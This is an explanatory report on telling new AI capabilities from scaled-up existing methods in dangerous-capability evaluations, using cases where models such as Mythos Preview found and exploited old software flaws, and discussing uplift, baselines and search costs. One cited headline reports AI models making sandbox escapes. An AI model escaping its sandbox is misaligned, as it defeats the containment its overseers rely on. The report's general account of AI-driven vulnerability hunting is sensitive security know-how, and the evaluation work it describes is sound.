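# Telling New AI Capabilities from Existing Methods at Larger Scale in Dangerous-Capability Evaluations

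## What it means for a finding to be out of reach without AI

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether an AI model could help cause serious harm, for example through cyberattacks or biological weapons. It can be hard to tell whether their results show a new ability or an old one at larger scale, and the same problem arises when models find things outside a test. In October 2026, government officials from the United States to Japan told companies to patch two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs on nearly 70% of websites, or consider taking their sites offline. The flaws had been in the code for decades, and researchers found them partly with an OpenAI model, as Sabin reported in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (2026). Officials have to decide whether such a discovery shows that AI can now do something nobody could do before, or only that nobody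 had searched the code thoroughly enough.

The details of the PHP case don't settle whether people could have found the flaws without AI. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, a statement from the same day, the security firm Calif found one of the flaws with the model GPT-5.6 Sol, and Wiz, a cloud security company, independently discovered and reported both. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*, the AI-assisted researchers started from a two-year-old bug that had stumped human developers, and within two weeks had working exploits, or programs that use a flaw to carry out an attack. If people had already noticed that something was wrong, the AI-assisted team's contribution was to prove that it was dangerous, which is significant but different from spotting the bug. Wiz's discovery is evidence that people could have found the flaws without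 AI only if Wiz didn't use AI.

### Three things people call novel

Arguments about AI and security use "novel" for at least three things:

- a finding that nobody had made before;
- a new kind of ability, such as a machine carrying out a type of reasoning that earlier machines could not;
- an AI-only finding, which is a result that no combination of people and non-AI tools could have reached at a feasible cost.

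A finding that people could have reached with earlier tools, given enough time and money, counts as a scaled existing method rather than an AI-only finding.

Security researchers call a software vulnerability a zero-day if it is unknown to those who could fix it. A newly reported zero-day may therefore not be a new discovery, since an attacker may have found it years ago and kept quiet. People also found zero-days before language models existed. So the fact that a model found one doesn't show whether the model has a new kind of ability, or whether anyone else could have found the same vulnerability.

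Finding a zero-day helps to rule out memory as the explanation for a model's success. If the answers to a test appear in a model's training data, a problem that evaluators call contamination, a high score may only show that the model remembers them. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) give this as a main reason why Anthropic moved from benchmarks of known flaws to hunting for unknown ones. This is a good reason for the change, but a person who finds a zero-day hasn't memorised the answer either, so ruling out contamination doesn't show that the finding was beyond a competent human.

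Without AI, a finding can be out of reach for a novice but not for an expert. *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) describes a case from November 2026 in which a reporter with no coding experience used two free AI models to find a new, critical flaw in a WordPress plugin, an add-on that more than 40,000 websites use, in six hours. People have long found flaws in web software without AI, and nothing about the case suggests that an experienced bug hunter would have failed to find this one. AI seems to have made the finding possible for someone without that experience.

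A new kind of ability is harder to define, because it depends on what the model is compared with. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek, quoted in InfoQ (2026), considers AI agents a different category of tool from earlier automatic bug finders, because an agent forms a hypothesis about the code, takes steps to confirm it, and explains how an attacker's input would reach the flaw. No earlier tool did all of that, but human security researchers do it as part of their job. One can accept Ptacek's whole description and still think that a good researcher could have found any particular flaw.

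A set of results might be out of reach without AI even though a person could have produced any one of them. Suppose an AI system gives an ordinary, competent code review to ten thousand software projects, each of which would take a specialist a month. No single review needs a new kind of ability, but together they amount to more than 800 years of specialist work, and no employer could hire enough specialists to finish them all this year.

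### How people search for flaws without AI

The comparison is mainly with two kinds of automatic tool. One is the fuzzer. Fuzzing means running a program on very many generated inputs and checking for crashes or other faults. Someone first writes a harness, which is code that passes the inputs to the part of the program under test. The fuzzer then generates and runs inputs, saving any that cause a fault. Modern fuzzers also track which parts of the program each input reaches and use that information to choose the next inputs. A person still has to work out what caused a crash.

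Static analysis means searching source code for flaws by rules or data-flow tracing, without running it. *A Comparative Study of Fuzzers and Static Analysis Tools* (Hassler, Görz and Lipp, 2025) describes a range of such tools. The simplest tools match the text of the code against known bad patterns. The most computationally demanding ones simulate the program's possible paths with symbols in place of actual values. All of them have to approximate, so they produce false positives, which are warnings about correct code.

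Ptacek complains that static analysers produce large numbers of hypothetical bugs, which take people a lot of work to sort, while fuzzers produce real crashes without context, which can go unresolved for months. When somebody claims that existing tools "missed" a flaw, it is therefore worth checking whether the tools reported it in output that nobody read.

People and machines both search for bugs much faster when they have a bug oracle, an automatic check on whether a test input has exposed a fault. AddressSanitizer is a good oracle for memory errors. It adds checks to C and C++ programs that detect when a program reads or writes outside the memory set aside for it. Carlini and colleagues call it a perfect crash oracle. Anthropic sent the makers of the Firefox browser 112 bugs that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found, and all of them were real.

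A logic bug makes a program break the rules it was meant to follow, often without crashing. For example, a payroll system that lets any employee approve their own raise can run normally, and a memory checker won't detect the fault. Detecting it requires knowing what the rules were supposed to be.

AI systems also use these older tools. Developers put the model inside a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, splits up the work and checks results. In Anthropic's scaffold, each copy of the model starts on a different file, reads the code for likely flaws, runs the program to test for them, and uses debuggers where they help. A final copy reviews the bug report. The debugger and the crash checker account for some of what the whole system achieves, so a fair comparison needs a tool-assisted human control, meaning skilled people given the same task and the best non-AI tools. A fuzzer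 running alone is a weak baseline.

### Possible, affordable, or likely anyway

"Reachable" is as slippery as "novel". It can mean possible in principle, affordable in practice, or likely to have happened anyway.

Almost any finding is possible in principle without AI. For example, a program that reads 16 bytes has 256^16 possible inputs, about 3.4 × 10^38, and a fuzzer that tried them all would find every input that crashes the program. Nobody will ever run that search, but it is possible in principle because no step in it requires AI.

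An invented example shows how far this lies from affordable. Suppose that one generated input in 10^16 triggers a certain flaw, and that a machine can try 10^9 inputs a day for one dollar. On average the search takes

10^16 ÷ 10^9 = 10^7 machine-days,

and costs $10 million. A volunteer project with $50,000 a year for fuzzing can't pay that. The flaw is possible to find in principle and unaffordable in practice.

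The same figures show that a flaw's age is weak evidence that it is subtle. The yearly $50,000 buys 5 × 10^13 inputs, which gives roughly a 0.5% chance of hitting the flaw in a given year. Over eighteen years the chance is 1 − 0.995^18, or about 9%, so eighteen years of steady fuzzing would miss the flaw about nine times in ten.

In the same example, a specialist could find the flaw by reading the code for sixty days at $1,500 a day, or $90,000 in total. The volunteers still couldn't afford that, but a large company easily could, so for the company this was never an AI-only finding, whatever the fuzzing would have cost. An AI model that finds the flaw for $20,000 has made the search 500 times cheaper than fuzzing and 4.5 times cheaper than the specialist. For anyone who could have hired the specialist, the second ratio is the relevant one. Some governments might even pay the $10 million for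 fuzzing, so there is no natural line between feasible and infeasible, and whether a finding counts as AI-only depends on whose budget is considered.

Hassler and colleagues cite earlier research showing that new bugs become exponentially harder to discover as fuzzing goes on. Finding a flaw that has survived years of testing might therefore take slightly more money than was already spent, or a million times more, and we can't tell which from its survival alone.

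Cost comparisons are also misleading when they count only the successful attempt. Carlini and colleagues report that the run that found one old flaw cost under $50, but that this number "only makes sense with full hindsight", because the whole search took a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000. The larger figure is fairer to compare with the cost of fuzzing or a specialist's salary, though it somewhat overstates the cost of finding one flaw, since the same runs produced several dozen other findings.

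Even if a specialist could have found the flaw without AI, it may be that nobody would have. In the invented example, the company could afford the specialist but may have had no reason to spend sixty days of a specialist's time on a volunteer project's code. Many real flaws last because of this sort of neglect. Schneier on Security's *Long-Lived Vulnerability in Microsoft Secure Boot* (2026) describes one in Secure Boot, the standard meant to stop a computer from starting up with tampered software. For 13 of Secure Boot's 14 years, anyone could have bypassed it with a technique simple enough for novice hackers, using old firmware images that were known to be defective and that Microsoft had left signed as trustworthy. The flaw lasted until researchers at the security firm ESET noticed it.

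A flaw in EDK II, the open-source code beneath most server firmware, is harder to classify. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) traces the faulty calculation back to April 2008. The package that contains it had lacked a designated maintainer since mid-2023, which suggests neglect. But researchers disclosed nine other bugs in the same package in January 2024, so at least some people had examined parts of it and either missed this flaw or not looked at the code containing it. Two companies' AI systems then found it independently within about four months, Google's in May 2026 and Anthropic's in early September. This is decent evidence that the flaw would have been found in 2026 without Anthropic's model, but much weaker evidence about whether it would have been found without any AI models.

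### Baselines and uplift

How much Anthropic's model added in the EDK II case depends on the counterfactual baseline, which is what evaluators call the results the same actor could have achieved without the AI model being tested. A pre-AI baseline includes only the tools available before modern AI models, while a post-AI baseline also includes AI models that were already available. Compared with a post-AI baseline that included Google's system, Anthropic's model added little to the discovery itself, though it also wrote a fix, tests and detection rules. How much it added compared with a pre-AI baseline remains an open question.

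*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, says an impressive skill becomes a dangerous capability when it materially weakens a constraint on some credible path to harm. How much it weakens that constraint depends on what the actor already has, so the paper makes comparison with a baseline part of the purpose of a dangerous-capability evaluation. The risk a model adds compared with a stated baseline is its marginal risk.

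When the actor is a person using the model, evaluators can measure the difference directly by comparing a group that has the model with a control group that doesn't. The resulting improvement in performance is the model's uplift. Suppose 30 of 100 people complete a task with the model and 12 of 100 complete it with only a search engine. The uplift is 18 percentage points. Researchers sometimes report the same result as an odds ratio, here (30/70) ÷ (12/88), or about 3.1, which makes the effect sound larger. If the control group had been given last year's AI model and 27 of them had succeeded, the same new model's uplift would be 3 points.

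Choosing the control group is therefore a large part of the work. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running such trials. One threat to validity they describe is a control condition that doesn't represent the relevant counterfactual. Baselines also shift during a study as AI tools spread into everyday work. They call "uplift study" a misnomer, because some of these studies find that AI access doesn't improve people's performance. Otto's six hours with the WordPress plugin had no control group, so they illustrate uplift but don't measure it.

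### Software and biology as test cases

An evaluator can check whether a software flaw is real by running the program. They can also partly test whether the flaw could have been found without AI, by running a fuzzer on the old version of the code or giving that code to experts who haven't heard about the flaw. This gets harder after the flaw is published, because experts and newly trained models may already know about it.

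Nobody can test the worst biological outcomes, so evaluators measure earlier steps, such as answering technical questions, writing a protocol, or completing safe laboratory tasks. They then have to argue how much the results show about the later steps. CSIS stresses that writing a workable protocol is far from producing a pathogen, which still requires materials, laboratories and physical experiments. A model could outperform experts on written tasks without removing most of those obstacles.

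People commonly take one of three views of the same findings. The first is that AI now finds what earlier methods could not. Carlini and colleagues write of a "qualitative difference", pointing to a flaw that Claude Mythos Preview found after years of fuzzing and human review had missed it. The second is that AI mostly makes existing methods cheaper and faster, so skilled people with good tools and enough time could have produced the same results. The third is that novelty is the wrong question, because what matters for safety is how much harm a model lets a particular actor do beyond what that actor could already do.

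## The view that AI now finds what earlier methods could not

Anthropic made the best-known case for this view in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave only to selected partners. Carlini and colleagues, who tested the model for the company, call it a "watershed moment for security". They credit language models with "intelligence, encyclopedic knowledge of prior bugs" and more diligence than any human could manage. On this account, a model understands code, unlike a fuzzer, and is more patient than a human reviewer.

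Carlini, Lucas and colleagues had made a similar case in February 2026 with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. They ran it on projects that fuzzers had already tested for millions of hours of computing time, and it found serious flaws, some decades old. In Ghostscript, a program that processes PDF files, the model first tried fuzzing and then read through the code, but found nothing significant. It then read the project's change history, noticed a security fix, and found another place in the code that needed the same fix, a method that human researchers use but no fuzzer does.

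Anthropic's claims about human experts are more modest than its claims about fuzzers. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the partner programme, says AI models can now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting flaws. Carlini and colleagues describe the results as ones "previously only achievable by expert professionals". If experts could achieve them, anyone able to hire those experts could have obtained them without AI. A full defence of the view therefore has to show that experts would in practice have kept missing these flaws, and the main evidence for this is that they had already missed them for decades.

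### Two old flaws

Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in the networking code of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security that many organisations use for firewalls. The flaw let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Two mistakes combine to cause it. The first is a missing check, which is usually harmless. The second is in code that looks unreachable, because an incoming message would have to meet two conditions that seem to contradict each other. The missing check makes it possible to meet both. A reviewer who noticed either mistake alone could reasonably have dismissed it.

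Carlini and colleagues don't say how much fuzzing this part of OpenBSD had received, so the case is mainly evidence about human reviewers. The FFmpeg case is better evidence about fuzzers. FFmpeg is a library for encoding and decoding video. Nearly every major video service relies on it, and researchers have written papers on how to fuzz media libraries like it. The mistake in its code dates from 2003 and became a vulnerability in 2010, when developers reorganised the code. It causes a fault only when a single video frame contains far more separate pieces than real video ever does.

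According to *Project Glasswing*, automated testing tools had run the faulty line in FFmpeg five million times without catching the problem. Carlini and colleagues cite this flaw as a sign of the "qualitative difference", but they don't consider the flaw critical and think it would be hard to turn into a working attack. FFmpeg's developers still publicly thanked Anthropic for the patches (PiunikaWeb, 2026).

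### The argument from survival

Both cases rely on the same reasoning. Carlini and colleagues argue that people audit these programs so often that "almost all trivial bugs have been found and patched", and that what remains is "almost by definition" hard to find. So a bug that a model finds in such code is probably one that existing methods miss.

An invented example shows why this is plausible. Suppose a program starts with 980 easy flaws and 20 hard ones, and each year testing finds half of the remaining easy flaws and none of the hard ones. After ten years, about one easy flaw is left (980 ÷ 2^10 ≈ 0.96), along with all 20 hard ones, so about 95% of the remaining flaws are hard.

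This assumes that people tested all of the code. Suppose instead that 5% of the easy flaws, or 49, are in files nobody tested. All 49 survive, so the program now has about 70 flaws, of which only 20 are hard. The share of hard flaws among the survivors has dropped from 95% to 29%, even though testers caught the other easy flaws at the same rate as before. A flaw can survive because existing methods can't find it or because nobody looked, and a little neglect can make the second reason more common.

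Anthropic's own examples include both new capabilities and existing methods applied at larger scale. In the FreeBSD operating system, Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw that could give an attacker complete control of a server. Carlini and colleagues stress the flaw's "relative simplicity". They conclude that a model can search nearly every important file, including those a person would skip on the assumption that "obviously someone would have checked that before". More reviewers could have given those files the same attention.

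Opus 4.6 found a flaw in OpenSC, a tool for smart cards, by searching for calls to functions that programmers often misuse. Existing fuzzers rarely reached the faulty line because the program runs it only when many conditions hold. A simple static analyser may well have been able to flag the line too, though somebody would have had to run it and read its output.

A flaw in CGIF, a library for GIF images, is better evidence that existing methods fall short. The code relied on compressed data being smaller than the original, which it almost always is. Opus 4.6 worked out from the compression method when this fails, and built a file that demonstrated the failure. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues note that tests could run every line of CGIF and take every branch without exposing the flaw, because triggering it requires a very specific sequence of operations.

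### Running a line without triggering its fault

The same point applies to the five million runs in FFmpeg. Suppose a program splits a restaurant bill by dividing the total by the number of diners. Testers could run that line five million times with tables of two to ten people and never see a problem, but it would fail the first time somebody entered zero. A large number of runs is little evidence that code works correctly unless the inputs vary in ways that could trigger a failure.

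Five million runs is also less testing than it sounds, since a machine doing a thousand runs a second would finish in under an hour and a half. *Project Glasswing* gives the number but not the tools used or the period the testing covered.

The number shows that the fuzzers reached the right line, but not how much more fuzzing it would have taken to trigger the fault, or whether a fuzzer set up to produce very strange video frames would have triggered it quickly. Only a direct test can settle that. The FFmpeg flaw is good evidence that fuzzing as people practised it for 16 years was not enough, which is a weaker claim than that fuzzing could not have found it.

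Logic bugs support the view better, at least in comparison with fuzzers, because they often cause no crash for a fuzzer to detect. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview can tell what code is supposed to do, and that it found several ways to bypass login checks completely. They also concede that they can't validate these findings as reliably as bugs that cause a crash, which they can check almost perfectly. Human testers also look for logic bugs, so the advantage is over fuzzers rather than all earlier methods.

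### Results across thousands of targets

Individual cases might be lucky finds, so Anthropic also tested its models on about a thousand projects from OSS-Fuzz, a programme that continuously fuzzes open-source software. It ran each model once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where a program accepts outside input. Carlini and colleagues graded the worst crash from each run on a five-tier scale, from a basic crash to a complete hijack, in which the attacker controls what the program does next.

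The earlier models Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each produced between 150 and 175 crashes at the lowest tier, about 100 at the second, and one at the third. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes at the two lowest tiers, a handful at the third and fourth, and ten complete hijacks of fully patched software.

These figures suggest two kinds of progress. The number of low-tier crashes slightly more than doubled, while complete hijacks went from zero to ten. The earlier models were already crashing software that fuzzers test continuously, so if those crashes show an advantage over fuzzing, the advantage didn't begin with Mythos Preview.

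The jump in exploit writing looks even larger in a test on the Firefox browser, where Mythos Preview produced a working exploit 181 times and Opus 4.6 only twice. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that Anthropic gave each model five attempts at each of 50 known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, or 250 trials per model. Every trial started from a crash that somebody had already found, so the test doesn't measure discovery. The test setup also left out the browser's sandbox and other defences, so an exploit that works in it wouldn't necessarily work against the real browser.

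Almost all of the 181 successes relied on the same two flaws. *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* (2026), a post on the blog flyingpenguin that is hostile to Anthropic's claims, points out that the success rate falls from 72.4% to 4.4% when those two flaws are removed. Even without them, Mythos Preview gained partial control of the program in about four out of five trials.

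*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, draws a similarly split conclusion from the public evidence. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the existing trend. It was less sure about the model's advantage in finding flaws. Reports of serious flaws at 21 organisations rose sharply after the model's release, but so did spending on the search, since Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in usage credits. Earlier models with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws.

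All of these headline numbers compare one AI model with another, as does outside testing by the UK government. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes "a step up over previous frontier models". Newer results make the same kind of comparison. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1, a successor, beats Claude Opus 5 on the OSS-Fuzz and Firefox tests. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the company said in November that Mythos 5.2 was better still at finding flaws. Large gains over last year's model show that AI is improving fast, but not that it has passed a well-funded team of people with good tools.

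Such a team would be affordable for many of these targets. Anthropic spent just under $20,000 on its search of OpenBSD, which would pay a specialist for about thirteen days at $1,500 a day. Carlini and colleagues don't report giving a specialist that much time to search it. Their closest comparison with human work is an estimate rather than a measurement. Expert penetration testers, who break into systems to test their security, said that some exploits the model wrote in hours would have taken them weeks, which implies that they could have written those exploits.

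Most of the discoveries appear to be real. In a May 2026 update on Project Glasswing, Anthropic reported that reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had assessed 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated as high or critical, and that 90.6% were valid. The reviewers confirmed the high or critical rating for only 62.4%. Help Net Security cautions that the findings sent for review probably weren't a random sample. It also looked at 27 findings with official vulnerability numbers, of which Mythos Preview had rated eight critical, and only one of the eight kept that rating. A model can be good at finding flaws in source code and still misjudge how dangerous they are, because the danger often depends on how people install and use the software.

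### What a zero-day rules out

Anthropic moved to testing Mythos Preview on unknown flaws (zero-days) partly because the model was nearing the maximum score on benchmarks of known flaws, and partly to rule out memorised answers. The worry about memorisation was justified, since the model sometimes referred to other people's published walkthroughs when Carlini and colleagues asked it to exploit some known Linux flaws. They write that with zero-days "we can be certain" the flaw wasn't in the training data.

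They can be certain only that the exact flaw was not in the training data. A closely related one may well have been, and FreeBSD is the disputed example. According to the blog flyingpenguin, the faulty FreeBSD code shares an ancestor with code in MIT Kerberos, which verifies users on a network. MIT fixed its version in 2007, and FreeBSD imported the unfixed code the following year. CIRCL's public record of the Kerberos flaw, *CVE-2007-3999 (GCVE-0-2007-3999)* (2007), describes the same type of memory error in the corresponding function. The blog concludes that the model merely retrieved the answer. Rival Security's *Mythos 'Discovered' a CVE Already in Its Training Data* makes a milder version of the argument, calling the finding "combinatorial creativity".

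In a reply to the blog, Nicholas Carlini said the model found the flaw on its own, inside a scaffold he had written for Linux and switched to FreeBSD. He added that the case was meant to showcase the exploit rather than the detection. His reply doesn't settle whether the model drew on the Kerberos fix, and neither critic has shown that it did.

Even if the model did retrieve the flaw from the public record, people had the same record for more than 18 years and didn't apply it to FreeBSD. However, people could check without AI whether other projects contain a copy of some faulty code. The possibility of retrieval therefore weakens the case for a new kind of reasoning, but not the case that models check things nobody else got around to checking.

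### What maintainers report

Maintainers of heavily tested software are well placed to judge this view because they know what their earlier tools found. Several Glasswing partners told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times faster. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Epoch AI notes that Mozilla rated the model as highly as elite human researchers but saw no entirely new classes of vulnerability.

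The most detailed account is *Myths in R2Land* (2026), by the developer of radare2, a toolkit for analysing compiled programs, who writes under the name pancake. Radare2 has over a million lines of code, and one person maintains most of it as a hobby. In October 2026 pancake signed it up for a free scanning service that Anthropic had just announced in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Two weeks later 372 reports arrived by email, each with a way to reproduce the problem. Pancake writes that he or she could test every one and spotted no false positives.

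The reports came after years of fuzzing, static analysis and memory checking, and after an earlier AI search with OpenAI's Daybreak, whose findings pancake says were all fixed early in the year. They covered memory errors but also login bypasses and other logic problems, some of which fuzzers rarely catch. This is some of the best testimony for the view, because pancake had used the older methods on the same code and was surprised by how much they had missed.

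However, pancake gives a lot of the credit to Anthropic's scaffold rather than to the model alone. Many of the patches that came with the reports needed reworking because they treated a symptom or left similar bugs in nearby code. When pancake searched for those similar bugs with other models, including Opus 5.5 and the inexpensive DeepSeek Flash, the list grew to roughly 1,500 findings, counting duplicates and problems that would need a redesign. If cheaper models could find that much more once they had an example to follow, a more persistent search would probably have found much of what the earlier searches missed.

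The lead maintainer of curl, a widely used library for transferring data, had the opposite experience. Curl is one of the most heavily audited codebases, and its maintainers had reportedly used several AI scanners before they tried Mythos Preview. Epoch AI reports that the model found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. The maintainer saw "no evidence" that it found problems at a more advanced level than the earlier tools. Both projects had already been through an AI search, so that alone can't explain why radare2 got 372 reports and curl got one. Radare2 was scanned months later, probably with a stronger model, but far more people had also examined curl.

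## The view that AI makes existing methods cheaper and faster

Mozilla, which was very impressed by AI, provides some of the best evidence that it mostly speeds up what people could already do. In *The zero-days are numbered* (2026), which announced the 271 fixes in Firefox 150, Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, wrote that the team had seen no bug that was beyond an elite human researcher. Holley also wrote that the team so far knew of no type of flaw, however complex, that people could find and the model couldn't.

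These two statements are compatible. The best people could have found everything the model found, and the model could find every kind of bug that they could. That would mean the model and an elite researcher can find roughly the same kinds of flaw, but it doesn't show how fast each of them works. Two translators might both be able to translate every book in a library, although one needs a week and the other a lifetime. The model could also miss particular bugs of a kind it usually finds. And Mozilla could judge only the bugs it had seen, so there may still be flaws that people and models have all missed.

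The difference in speed is large. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that the company fixed roughly 20 to 30 Firefox security bugs from all sources each month in 2025. At that rate, 271 fixes would have taken nine to fourteen months. In April 2026 alone, Mozilla fixed 423. Only about 37 of these came from its own use of fuzzing and other techniques that don't rely on AI models. That is slightly more than the total it fixed in a typical month of 2025.

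Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. It bases high ratings on the symptoms of a crash, usually without building an exploit, so not all 180 are necessarily exploitable.

Holley doesn't expect future models to find flaws that people can't understand, because people design software like Firefox in modules so that they can reason about it. This is a decent argument about code that people wrote, but Holley concedes in a footnote that code could become too hard for people to understand as AI writes more of it.

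The same post partly supports the view that AI finds what earlier methods could not. Holley wrote that only a few months earlier, computers were "completely incapable" of finding bugs by reasoning through source code. So the existing method that AI has made cheaper must be a skilled person reading code. It can't be fuzzing, because fuzzing has steeply diminishing returns. If each further bug takes twice as many machines as the last, making computing a hundred times cheaper yields only six or seven more bugs (2^6.6 ≈ 100), and Mozilla's jump was far bigger.

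### Unattended, not invisible

Anyone who argues that people could have found these flaws has to explain why they didn't. A May 2026 post on The Build, a blog about the database PostgreSQL, tries to explain this for three vulnerabilities that the project had recently fixed. The best known was in pgcrypto, an optional encryption add-on, and had been there since about 2005.

The blogger gives three reasons why a skilled worldwide community missed the bugs. Whether one function is safe depends on checks made in other functions, which people are bad at keeping track of. Fuzzers waste most of their time on inputs that the add-on rejects at the first step. And no developer feels personally responsible for trying to break the add-ons. The blogger concludes that the bugs were "unattended" rather than invisible. An AI tool called Xint Code did what a careful auditor with unlimited patience would do.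 Its speed was new, as an agent needed a weekend for work that would take an expert a month.

The tool's maker, the security firm Theori, describes it in much the same way. Theori's *Announcing Xint Code* (2025) says the company has "automated the human bug finding workflow".

However, only one of the three vulnerabilities fits this explanation well. That is the pgcrypto flaw, for which PostgreSQL's official notice, *CVE-2026-2005* (2026), credits the Xint Code team. The blogger also credits the tool with finding a second flaw, but PostgreSQL's *CVE-2026-2006* (2026) credits Paul Gerste and Moritz Sanft and places the flaw in the core server rather than an add-on. The blogger's own examples of well-guarded code are core components, so neglect of the add-ons can't explain this flaw. The third flaw affects only versions 18.0 and 18.1, according to PostgreSQL's *CVE-2026-2007* (2026), so it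 can't have gone unnoticed for twenty years.

It isn't clear whether Gerste and Sanft worked without AI. If they did, their discovery would be strong evidence for this view, because people would have found a comparable flaw at the same hacking contest without it. The Build's earlier post, *Two Decades, Two RCEs*, says both teams that attacked PostgreSQL there used AI-assisted fuzzers. But the later post says Xint Code doesn't fuzz at all, so the blog isn't a reliable source on which tools each team used.

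The comparison between a weekend and a month also assumes that an expert was free and that a month of reading would have been enough to notice the flaw. The blogger says only that the two approaches "might produce comparable results".

It also counts only the month spent on the add-on with the flaw. Suppose a database had 40 add-ons, one of them with a serious flaw, and an expert needed 20 working days at $1,500 a day to read each. Reading the flawed one would cost $30,000, but nobody would know in advance which one it was. On average, the expert would finish reading it after 20.5 months, at a total cost of about $615,000. Theori says it gave Xint Code each project's entire repository, so nobody had to choose where to look.

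### What a search costs

People can easily make the same mistake about the price of an AI search. The online essay *Claude Mythos* describes the OpenBSD result as "A 27-year-old flaw for fifty dollars", but that is the price of the successful run alone, and Carlini and colleagues paid for a thousand runs.

The thousand runs together cost under $20,000, or at most $20 each on average. If one run in a thousand finds the flaw, the expected cost of finding it is

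$20 ÷ 0.001 = $20,000.

Somebody with only $50 could pay for two average runs, which would have about a 0.2% chance of success. The $50 is what the successful run cost, and nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

Even the $20,000 is a rough estimate, because one success is little evidence of how often a run succeeds. If the true chance were one in 5,000 per run, a thousand runs would still find the flaw about 18% of the time, and the expected cost of finding it would be $100,000.

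The cost per finding is lower if the search's several dozen other findings are counted. If there were 40 in total, each cost about $500, although the old flaw was the most serious of them. A similar search of FFmpeg took several hundred runs and cost about $10,000. For anyone deciding whether to search a new codebase, the relevant figure is the cost of the whole search. The $50 figure is closer to the cost for someone who already knows which file to read. The security firm AISLE put the small models it tested in roughly that position.

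None of these figures includes the cost of people's time. Finding flaws has become much cheaper, but fixing them apparently hasn't. When Carlini and colleagues published their results in early April, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities Anthropic had found. At Mozilla, over 100 people contributed code to the effort.

Sorting real flaws from false alarms also takes less work now, at least for flaws that a test can confirm. Mozilla tried auditing code with older models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, but they raised too many false alarms to be used at scale. It attributes the improvement since then to better models and to a scaffold, built on its existing fuzzing infrastructure, that lets the model write and run a test for each suspected bug.

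### Earlier jumps in volume

Automatic tools have suddenly found large numbers of bugs before. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security began paying for a static-analysis scan of widely used open-source software. Washington Technology's *Open-source software bug hunt results released* (2006) reports that the three-year, $1.2 million grant went to Coverity, Stanford University and Symantec, and that the scanning software originated in Stanford's computer science department.

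Developers fixed about 6,000 defects in the first year, or 16 a day, according to a company statement posted by Smith (2007) in *6,000 Bug Fixes in 1st Year of Coverity Scan Site*. InternetNews' *Homeland Security Helps Reduce Open Source Flaws* reported that the total later passed 8,500 across 250 projects. At that total, the grant works out to about $140 per defect, less than the $500 per finding on OpenBSD, but many software defects aren't security flaws and the grant didn't pay for all the work of fixing them.

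A patient programmer could have made the same checks by hand, but the scanner made them across 35 million lines of code. Coverity reported an average false-positive rate below 14%.

One scan didn't find every defect. InternetNews' *Finding Open Source Bugs Like Klocwork* reports that a rival company's analyser apparently found hundreds more in three projects, in code that Coverity had reported as having none. Something similar may have happened with curl. Mythos Preview found just one low-severity flaw there in the spring, but by October curl's maintainer had 22 vulnerabilities to fix in a single release, according to *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026). New searches often find new flaws, so finding many is weak evidence on its own that older methods could not have found them.

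The first large fuzzing programmes followed the same pattern. Google (2011) downloaded 20 terabytes of Flash files and picked out about 20,000 that exercised as much of Adobe's Flash software as possible. It then used 2,000 processor cores for three weeks, or about 115 years of work for a single core, to flip random bits in those files and wait for crashes. This was an existing technique, and the run led to 106 security bug reports. According to Black Hat Europe's *ClusterFuzz* (2019), Google's fuzzing system ran on more than 25,000 cores by 2019 and had found over 8,000 security vulnerabilities.

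Jurczyk and Coldwind (2014), two Google engineers, also ran a fuzzing campaign on FFmpeg. They started with 500 cores and what they call "trivial mutation algorithms", then moved to 2,000 cores and better methods. Their work led to more than a thousand fixes in a little over two years, but it missed a flaw already in the code that Mythos Preview later found. The precedents show that a known principle can produce a huge jump in the number of flaws found, and that more of one method can still miss flaws that another method finds. A supporter of the view that AI makes existing methods cheaper and faster can answer that Mythos Preview found the flaw by careful reading, which is older than fuzzing.

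The current increase is larger. Anthropic reports that its Glasswing partners found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws in their first month, compared with Coverity's 6,000 fixes of all kinds in a year. Counts of findings and fixes aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is wide enough that calling the work "the same thing, only faster" may understate the practical change.

### When a lower price changes who can attack

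The main objection to this view is that a large enough fall in cost changes who can act and how often. Mozilla acknowledges that browser makers aimed to make exploits so expensive that only attackers with nearly unlimited budgets could afford them, and never expected to eliminate every exploit. If the high cost of exploits was what protected users, a much lower cost removes that protection, even when every attack is of a familiar type.

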